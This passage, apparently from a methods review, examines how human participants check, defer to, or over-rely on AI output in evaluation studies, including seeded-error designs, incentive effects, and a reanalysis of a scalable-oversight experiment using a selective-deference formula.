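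The Offloading Score doesn't depend on whether the AI was right, so it cannot measure over-reliance by itself. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how their own program worked. Developers with higher scores for offloading knew slightly less about their programs, but the correlation was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Removing the points that fit a line worst usually improves the fit, so the stronger figure is only suggestive. Some of these 11 may have used offloading as a way to learn. Five said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange.

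### Planting errors to see who catches them

None of these instruments shows whether someone who changed nothing had read the text. Seeded errors can be used to check this because they give a careful reader something to change, such as the twice-subtracted discount in the earlier invoice example.

One planted error is rarely enough to distinguish a careful reader from someone who pastes the text without reading it and so keeps every error. If a careful reader catches 80% of errors of a certain kind, a fifth of careful readers will miss a single error and appear not to have read the text. With four errors, the chance that a careful reader misses all of them is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%, if each catch is independent.

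A specific correction is good evidence that a person engaged with the AI's output, but a missed error is weaker evidence that they did not. The person may not have looked, may have looked but not known enough to spot the error, or may have noticed something odd and decided to trust the AI. Evaluators should therefore plant errors that participants could reasonably find with the knowledge and sources they have. They should also include some correct output for comparison, because a person who rejects everything will catch every error without using any judgement.

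*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this method. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. In one group the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, in another it had information from a survey, and in the control group it had neither. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 AI suggestions and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The study measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in the final list.

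Because the window contained both plausible and impossible uses, the measure can distinguish selecting suggestions from copying them all. Someone who pastes everything submits ten of each, while a perfect selector submits only the ten plausible ones. The groups did not clearly differ in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Compared with the control group, the memory group accepted 0.12 more on average and the survey group 0.17 more, each with a standard error of 0.20. The memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Counting all copied suggestions together would have made it look as though memory increased reliance, without showing that the clearest increase was in plausible suggestions.

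The measure has two weaknesses. First, some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle, for example, and a few paperclips will weigh down a sheet of paper. A participant who accepted those uses may have correctly judged that they would work. Second, the payment rules made some copying reasonable. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that each plausible use would earn 10 cents, with a two-dollar bonus if all twenty were plausible. Anyone who had given up on the bonus lost nothing by including a doubtful suggestion.

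### Which habits went with missed errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* combined seeded errors with a detailed log of what people did. The 77 participants, from two universities, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot under a 15-minute limit for each round. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false information and to defend it when participants asked about it. There were three tasks:

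- In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot offered a wrong ranking. Over-reliance was the difference between participants' errors with the chatbot and their errors without it.
- In the summary task, participants condensed a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, and over-reliance was the share of them that remained in the participant's summary.
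- In the travel task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, and over-reliance was again the share that remained.

To find common habits, the researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group windows with similar sequences of actions. They then checked whether the people in each group had high or low over-reliance scores on that task.

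| Task | Habits that went with high over-reliance | Habits that went with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Returning to the chatbot for each item; pausing for a long time and then asking it a follow-up question | Reading the chatbot's answer and then ranking the items alone |
| Summary | Scrolling quickly to a prominent spot and copying or pasting a long block | Reading the task at the start; making small edits at precise places |
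| Travel | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | Reading the task at the start; one to three copy-and-paste actions a minute, sometimes followed by edits |

Relying on any one signal is risky because over-reliance looked different in each task. In the travel task, over-reliant participants stood out by pasting heavily. In the quiz, people entered their rankings by clicking, so a paste count would have missed the over-reliant participants. They stood out instead by switching between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds.

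Pauses and follow-up questions in the quiz were also poor evidence of verification. Nine participants paused on the task page, then typed and revised a question to the chatbot. This pattern appeared only among people with high over-reliance. Some had noticed a problem, but they raised it with the chatbot that had made the mistake. One asked how salt tablets could be useful, and one discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Counting follow-up questions as checks would have misclassified these participants.

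A different kind of pause was associated with low over-reliance. In the summary and travel tasks, some participants scrolled slowly through the task page, stopping at times, before they turned to the chatbot. Several participants with low over-reliance scores said they had first formed a rough idea of their own answer. That would have given them something to compare the chatbot's answer with, although people who like to plan may also be more careful in general.

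The over-reliance scores also have problems. A participant who writes a very short summary will leave out many of the planted errors along with other content, and so look careful. In the quiz, someone whose own ranking was as bad as the chatbot's could copy the false ranking and show no change in error. Because the chatbot did not correct itself when challenged, its errors may also have been harder to catch than those of a model that does.

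These habits are not yet a reliable test of over-reliance. The software found 154 groups of similar windows, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks for consistency. Only 18 of those were linked to clearly high or low over-reliance. Each window carried the participant's score for the whole task, so the study shows what over-reliant people tended to do, but not which action led them to accept an error. The researchers acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data for a predictive model. A cut-off such as "five pastes a minute" would also flag people who read each paragraph carefully before pasting it.

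## Why some participants check and others do not

In the model by Huang and colleagues, checking an AI's answer is worthwhile if the AI may well be wrong, the person can find and fix the mistake, and a right answer is worth the effort. Researchers have since varied or measured each of these conditions in experiments, along with some influences the model leaves out, such as teammates and graders.

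### The effort of correcting the AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people through the online platform Prolific and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes. Some came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, some had garbled digits, and some broke the rules in the instructions. The experiment had three random manipulations:

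- Participants who marked a figure as wrong either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- The figures in the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Only the first manipulation, requiring people to type corrections, made a clear difference. People with this requirement flagged fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, versus 66% without the requirement; p = 0.028). This small advantage disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

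The extra work seems to have made people more likely to answer "correct" in general, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at total accuracy would miss this change, and counting only accepted errors would suggest that the requirement did harm.

Most human-plus-AI tests have a similar imbalance, usually a larger one. Accepting a chatbot's report takes a few seconds, but replacing a faulty section may take half an hour. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that one group judges the AI's output and another corrects what the first group flags. That makes sense for producing data, but it would not suit a benchmark that is meant to measure what one person can do with an AI. (Some interfaces do the opposite and make accepting harder, which a later section covers.)

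Surprisingly, seeing three wrong figures in a row did not make participants more wary. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table separately. A simpler explanation may be that the task apparently gave no feedback, so participants who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a six-question survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Because the survey came first, the attitudes cannot have resulted from how people did in the task, but they may correlate with other traits the researchers did not measure.

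The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven tables contained errors, so a participant who rejected every figure would score 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted every figure. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptics' general suspicion would mostly lead them to reject correct answers, and they might well do worse than everyone else. The results are better evidence that sceptics accept fewer errors than that they are better reviewers.

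Beck and colleagues recruited the other 1,554 participants, who had not taken the survey, directly from Prolific when too few survey respondents came back. Their results resembled those of the more AI-friendly half. Since researchers who use Prolific would normally get people like these, this suggests that a typical online sample will accept more of an AI's errors than the surveyed group, which was recruited to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. But the surveyed participants had also returned for a second task, so they may have been more conscientious.

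### Pay and feedback

The bonus in the emissions task was probably too small to test whether money matters. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95.

A stronger scheme changed behaviour in one of three experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across the experiments, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers to short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

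Participants could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each one. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

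That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, so the figure presumably includes many mistakes that participants would have made anyway, which Schemmer and colleagues would exclude. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay and feedback together. Just over half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received neither pay nor feedback. Among people who had opened the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, but they still followed its wrong answers more often than not. They also followed its right answers slightly more often than the others did (92.2% against 87.6%). Pay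 and feedback therefore made participants more discerning, whereas the typing requirement in the emissions task only made people less inclined to object.

The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. The design gives some reason to suspect the feedback, since it would soon have revealed that the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Paying participants for accuracy changes a benchmark little, but giving them feedback on every item also teaches them about the AI, so by the later items they know more about it than a new user would.

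In the second experiment, participants with only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). With the chatbot available, the participants with the time limit were much less accurate (38.9% against 51.9%), partly because an unanswered puzzle counted as wrong. The developers in the Offloading Score study, by contrast, handed more of the work to AI when they had less time. Perhaps a deadline encourages delegation mainly when the task is long enough for delegation to save a lot of time.

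People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, which fits the results on attitudes in the emissions task. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported less trust because they had noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

### Skill

Motivation does not help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. In the emissions task, participants caught 82% of the garbled digits but only 31% of the figures that broke the rules in the instructions. Spotting the rule-breaking figures took some understanding of how companies report emissions.

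*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied skill more directly. Its 36 participants, who all had at least basic Python, completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that failed the supplied tests (a blatant defect), and one that passed them but broke one of the task's requirements (a silent defect). The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

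| Silent defects | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did some check beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| A targeted check produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Participant repaired the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Nearly everyone checked the program in some way, so participants differed mainly in how well they checked. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better.

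Repair rates rose with self-rated Python proficiency, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents did not predict repairs. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the rates are rough, and a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit from experience with agents. Still, evaluators who want participants capable of catching errors should probably prioritise subject knowledge over familiarity with AI when recruiting.

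A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If it holds up, the order of items in a benchmark could affect how many errors people catch. It would also fit the emissions task, where early errors, which were easy to miss, made no difference.

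### Confidence

Participants in the programming study were poor judges of their own checks. They failed to repair 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Confidence before a task better predicts who will ask for help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

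People requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events. They were more likely to request it, and kept more of its text, if they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot of confidence in the AI. Only 15% of the plans written with the AI's advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those written without the advice.

The people who declined advice may have been better planners, so a second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to see the advice or not, and removed two more steps from it. Participants who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who did not. The AI's plan therefore caused some people to leave out steps they would otherwise have thought of. Confidence in the AI did not predict who restored the missing steps in either experiment, and self-confidence predicted this only in the second.

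Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this, because missing steps are harder to notice than false statements, and the researchers offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event. In the second experiment, plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% without it. Keeping most of the AI's detailed text was therefore a sensible way to compete for the bonus, even with three steps missing.

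### Teammates and graders

People may also check less when they share responsibility for the result. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students on a data analytics course after three individual assignments and three team assignments. When students had used a language model, they reported running tests on its output in 59.5% of cases for individual work and 20.5% for team work. The share who reported no verification rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

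This is weak evidence that working in a team causes people to check less. The first team assignment involved choosing a topic and finding data, so there was no code to test. The later ones involved code, but a student who ran no tests may have had a teammate who did. The figures are also self-reported, and students were not randomly assigned to work alone or in teams. An evaluator who tests teams should therefore record what the whole team checked as well as what each member checked.

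In a randomised experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a person would. The first group pasted text into 20.1% of their captions and the second into 10.4%.

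The experiment did not provide an AI assistant, so pasting suggests that participants used outside tools. It does not prove that they used AI, since some may have written a caption elsewhere and pasted it in. The evidence for the difference is also weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) implies, because the test seems to treat every caption as independent, even though 26 participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. About ten more such participants in the ChatGPT group would produce the whole difference.

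If the effect is real, telling participants that a language model will grade them may encourage them to paste AI output. This could also affect the people-alone condition if participants secretly use AI there. Almog and colleagues suggest that people may care more about a human's approval. Participants who expected a human grader said a high score would make them happier, although the difference was modest (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

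### How recruitment and pay affect the result

Whether participants check the AI's answers depends partly on conditions the evaluator sets: how much work it takes to correct the AI, what participants earn for accuracy, whether they get feedback, how long they have, whether they work alone and what they know about the grader. It also depends on participants' attitudes toward AI, their confidence and their knowledge of the subject, which the evaluator can influence by choosing where to recruit and whom to screen out.

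The repair rates from the programming study illustrate how much recruitment could affect a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks and the AI makes a silent error on 20 of them. If participants never spoil a correct program, beginners who repair 16.7% of the errors would reach a human-plus-AI score of about 83. Advanced programmers who repair 57.1% would reach about 91, eight points higher with the same AI and tasks.

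Pay and feedback can also change uplift, because they affect how people perform without AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each participant answered one puzzle without the chatbot, which allows a rough comparison. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and uplift is in percentage points.

| Condition | Without chatbot | With chatbot available | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy pay or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 | +7.2 |
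| Accuracy pay and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 | −0.9 |

With one unaided answer per person, the difference between the two uplifts could be due to chance. The chatbot was also designed to be wrong about half the time, so a better one would probably produce a positive uplift in both conditions. But the same chatbot looks useful in the first row and useless in the second, mainly because people who had pay and feedback did much better on their own. Two evaluations of the same model are therefore hard to compare unless both report how participants were recruited and paid, and what feedback they received.

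## Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

On a general knowledge test, a participant might answer the questions she knows and paste in the AI's answers to the rest without checking them. This strategy, selective deference, is a form of fallback because she submits the AI's answers where she has none of her own. Unlike a participant who copies everything, she contributes her own knowledge, so she and the AI together can outscore either of them alone. Her submission still includes every mistake the AI makes on the questions she hands over.

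### How the pair can win without any checking

The expected score is

score = k·p + (1 − k)·a

where *k* is the share of questions the person answers alone, *p* is her accuracy on those, and *a* is the AI's accuracy on the rest. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. She knows half of them and gets 95% of that half right. On the other half she can only guess, which gives 25%. The table shows the expected number of right answers with a weaker and a stronger AI.

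| | 50 questions she knows | 50 questions she doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 47.5 | 12.5 | 60 |
| AI that is 70% accurate, alone | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Selective deference to that AI | 47.5 | 35 | 82.5 |
| AI that is 98% accurate, alone | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Selective deference to that AI | 47.5 | 49 | 96.5 |

With the weaker AI, the pair scores 12.5 points more than the AI alone and 22.5 more than the person alone, even though no one checks any of the AI's answers. With the stronger AI, the pair scores 1.5 points less than the AI alone, so the person would score higher by copying all of the AI's answers.

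If the AI is equally accurate on both halves, the pair's lead over the AI is *k*(*p* − *a*). The lead therefore disappears once the AI is as accurate as she is on the questions she knows, which is 95% in this example. Uplift, by contrast, equals (1 − *k*) times the difference between the AI's accuracy and her accuracy when guessing, so it grows from 22.5 to 36.5 points as the AI improves, even though her way of working doesn't change.

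Selective deference can also look like error correction. The weaker AI is wrong on 30 questions, 15 of which she knows. She gets about 14 of those 15 right without looking at its answers, so she appears to correct nearly half of its errors. Splitting her score by whether the AI was right, as the next section does, would not show that she never checked the AI's answers.

### What the example assumes

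The example assumes that the AI is equally accurate on the questions she knows and on the others. In practice, questions that are hard for people may also be hard for the AI. Suppose it still gets 70% overall, but 90% on the questions she knows and only 50% on the rest. The pair then scores 47.5 + 25 = 72.5%, barely above the AI alone. If the two accuracies are swapped, the pair scores 92.5%. In both cases, the formula holds only if *a* is the AI's accuracy on the questions she hands over. Evaluators usually know its overall accuracy instead, which can be badly misleading.

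*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a more general version of this condition. It applies to any rule that picks a final answer using the person's answer, the AI's answer and how confident each is. Such a rule can outperform both the person and the AI only if their errors are not too strongly correlated. The result doesn't cover conversations in which the two arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

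The person must also recognise which questions she can answer correctly. If she is right on only 60% of the questions she keeps, the pair scores 30 + 35 = 65% with the weaker AI, five points below the AI alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that always following the more confident party can even do worse than the less accurate party alone.

People seem to divide work by confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were more confident in themselves were less likely to delegate to the AI, even after the analysis controlled for how accurate they believed the AI was. The event planners in the study by Colombatto and colleagues showed a similar tendency. Whether dividing work this way raises the score depends on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

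### A well-known success and a simpler explanation

Selective deference may explain part of an influential result from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions by talking to an unreliable chatbot. The questions came from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants could not search the web for either task, and they had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story.

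| Task | People alone | Model alone | Model with the best prompting tried | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 75.4 |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 76.8 |

People using the model scored much higher than either people alone or the model alone, and even with the best prompting the model remained about 10 points behind them. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each, but excluded one who scored 84% on MMLU unaided and one who scored 89% on QuALITY, because they wanted participants who knew less than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question. This could have taught them when to trust the model, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

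On MMLU, participants described asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between, so that the model could not stick to its earlier answer. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and checked them against the story. Bowman and colleagues suggested that such strategies helped people get more out of the model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result: participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. Their main evidence is the length of the conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each extra message multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.93, so five extra messages would lower a 75% chance to about 68%. Accuracy was highest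 when participants sent no messages. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider gap when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, with an average of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones.

QuALITY showed no such pattern (4.53 messages for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones). Recchia and colleagues think this is because participants had not read the stories and so could not answer from their own knowledge. That is a little too strong, since people without the model got 48.6% right in the same five minutes, about twice what guessing would give. But the contrast with MMLU gives their explanation some support. The number of messages varied about as much on QuALITY as on MMLU in the original experiment, so the time limit did not simply force all conversations to the same length.

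The message counts are still weak evidence of deference. The evidence is correlational, and easy questions need fewer messages whatever the strategy. Someone who carefully verified every answer would also send few messages when the first check was enough, and more on hard questions, which she would get wrong more often. The 399 MMLU conversations also came from four people, so a single knowledgeable participant who wrote few messages could produce much of the difference.

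The average message counts also don't fit the simplest form of the strategy, in which a person sends no messages if they know the answer and one if they defer at once. Participants sent more than four on average, even for questions they got right. Some may have questioned the model, learned nothing useful and then deferred, but the counts are not enough to tell them apart from people who found the answer by questioning it.

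The formula gives a different kind of support. Suppose the MMLU participants were right on 95% of the questions they knew and guessed at random on the others. To score 57.2% alone, they would have had to know 46% of the questions. Deferring on the other 54% to a model that is 57.2% accurate gives

0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.572 = 0.746

or about 75%, almost exactly the observed 75.4%. If they were right on only 80% of the questions they kept, the same calculation gives about 71%. Selective deference could therefore account for most or all of the gain on MMLU, provided that participants had a good sense of what they knew and that their errors were independent of the model's. The first condition is plausible, because their stated confidence without the model differed from their accuracy by only about six points on average. None of this shows that they actually used the strategy. It does show that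 a high combined score is not enough to establish that people evaluated the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that selective deference does not explain why people with the model outperformed the model alone by just as much on QuALITY. Looking up the model's quotations in the story may well be part of the reason.

The formula also helps explain why people's scores with different models in *ChatBench* were closer together than the models' own scores. If people answer a share *k* of the questions themselves, any difference between two models shrinks to (1 − *k*) of its original size. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer in free text, GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8B by 25 points on average. The gap was 9 points among people who could use the models straight away and 5 among those who first had to answer on their own. It may have been smaller in the second group because people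 who had already worked out an answer kept it more often. But selective deference is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing, because participants also caught some of the models' reasoning mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

On mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o scored higher than people alone but lower than GPT-4o alone, as the formula predicts for a strong model. People also lost points by leaving out parts of the question when they typed it in, a loss the formula does not include. In pilot tests, college-level questions were too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the model's first answer with little discussion. This is selective deference with *k* close to zero, which is almost the same as copying every answer.

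### When people know too little to be selective

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language).

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% correctly. Assisted participants who only talked to it got 69%, significantly less than the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options got 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. The longer version of the paper puts unaided accuracy at 55%, slightly above chance, and at only 60% on questions where people said they were doing more than guessing. In the formula, *p* was about 60% and the AI's accuracy about 75%, so every answer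 people kept would have tended to lower the combined score. Recchia and colleagues think participants used selective deference rarely or badly here. Short conversations, which had predicted success on MMLU, did not predict it in this experiment.

Some people caught the model's errors by questioning it. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered incorrectly before the experiment, and 72 got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct option and gave arguments for it. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or combined several of the model's replies. On a two-option question, noticing a contradiction may be enough, since there is only one other answer to choose.

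In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants rated how likely each option was, read an answer from GPT-4 and rated the options again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final rating. They knew that the AI's answers were usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

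Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for the AI. After doing their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing they had found specifically contradicted it. Another could not follow the legal material and went with the AI because it was usually right. The second wave of recruits also became more confident in wrong answers, despite earning a $15 bonus for each correct answer, compared with 20 cents in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

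These participants often looked things up to check the AI's answer, but many searched for evidence that supported it instead of trying to find out whether it was wrong.

A separate group of ten people did the same task with web search but no AI and scored 73%, about the same as the assisted groups. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. But the result raises the possibility that seeing the AI's answer first made the strongest researchers do worse.

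### When the alternative is "I don't know"

In most multiple-choice tests, a participant who cannot answer may as well defer to AI advice, because a blank scores the same as a mistake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

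In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask the AI for advice declined 3% of the time. In the other four, where nothing depended on accuracy, the rates were 17–36% without AI and 1–6% with it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

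The fall in accuracy suggests that people used the AI for more than filling gaps in their knowledge. If they had asked it only about questions they could not answer, they would have kept the right answers they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the advice led people to abandon answers they knew or could have worked out. But some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the marking was generous. For example, it accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who replaced a guess of "green" with the AI's wrong answer would lose a point without giving up any knowledge.

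Three of the experiments also tested financial incentives. Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so slightly less often than unpaid participants (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another). Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments. But people with AI still declined only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

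Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But it could still have been sensible given what participants knew, since they apparently got no feedback and had little chance to discover how bad the advice was. Someone who assumed that the AI was right 60% of the time would expect to gain 2 cents by submitting its answer and nothing by declining. The experiments show that people readily trust an AI's answer when they have no evidence about its accuracy on the topic, but not that they would continue to do so after learning how often it was wrong. None of the experiments tested an AI that was usually right or recorded whether people looked up the answer elsewhere.

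When an AI starts answering questions it used to decline, the change matters most to an evaluator where a wrong answer is worse than none, as in medical or legal advice. A benchmark that gives no credit for declining would raise the AI's score for its occasional right answers without lowering it for the new mistakes.

### Delegating before or after seeing the answer

Participants can hand over a question without seeing the AI's answer, or read the answer first and decide whether to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied both decisions in the same people. Its 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches, choosing two AI teammates for each match from a pool of 16.

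In the opening round of each question, any player or AI teammate could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and was shut out of the question. Teams could protect themselves by muting an AI, but they had to decide before the question began, judging the AI by its record and the topic without seeing its answer. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew all the answers in advance. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points.

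In the bonus round, each team recorded its own answer, saw suggestions with explanations from both AIs, and then gave a final answer. When a team had no answer or was unsure, which happened in 50.7% of cases, it adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Teams rarely abandoned a correct first answer.

This is close to selective deference. The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time. If all the correct answers came from cases where the team was confident, then by the formula, deferring on the rest would add 0.507 × 73.4, or 37.2 points, for a total of 79.8%, close to the 81.4% the teams actually scored. This estimate is somewhat high, because some of the correct first answers probably came from teams that were unsure.

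But the teams used some judgment when they deferred. Their two AIs sometimes disagreed, and the share of disagreements in which teams picked the correct AI rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the tournament. According to the study, this rules out simple defaulting, because teams that deferred at random would stay near 50%. The starting rate was well below 50%, so part of the increase may be noise, but the final rate suggests that teams learned to judge the suggestions.

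Teams also used agreement between the AIs as an easy check, citing it in 54.8% of their decisions. This worked well when the AIs agreed on the right answer, but when they agreed on a wrong one, teams abandoned correct first answers more than 10% of the time.

The questions favoured deference. The question writers had looked for topics on which people were strong and AI weak, or the reverse, so people and AI were less likely to fail on the same question than they would be on an ordinary test.

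## How acceptance changes the combined score

Several ways of working, including selective deference, can produce the same human-plus-AI score. Two formulas help to separate them. One splits the score between participants who copy the AI and those who check it, and the other splits it between questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong.

### When some participants copy everything

Suppose a share *s* of the participants submit the AI's answer to every question, while the rest check its answers in some way. If *a* is the AI-alone score and *v* is the average score of those who check, then

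score = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*v*

The table applies this to two invented tests. All scores are percentages.

| Share who copy | AI scores 70, checkers score 80 | AI scores 90, checkers score 85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 85 |
| Half | 75 | 87.5 |
| 90% | 71 | 89.5 |
| All | 70 | 90 |

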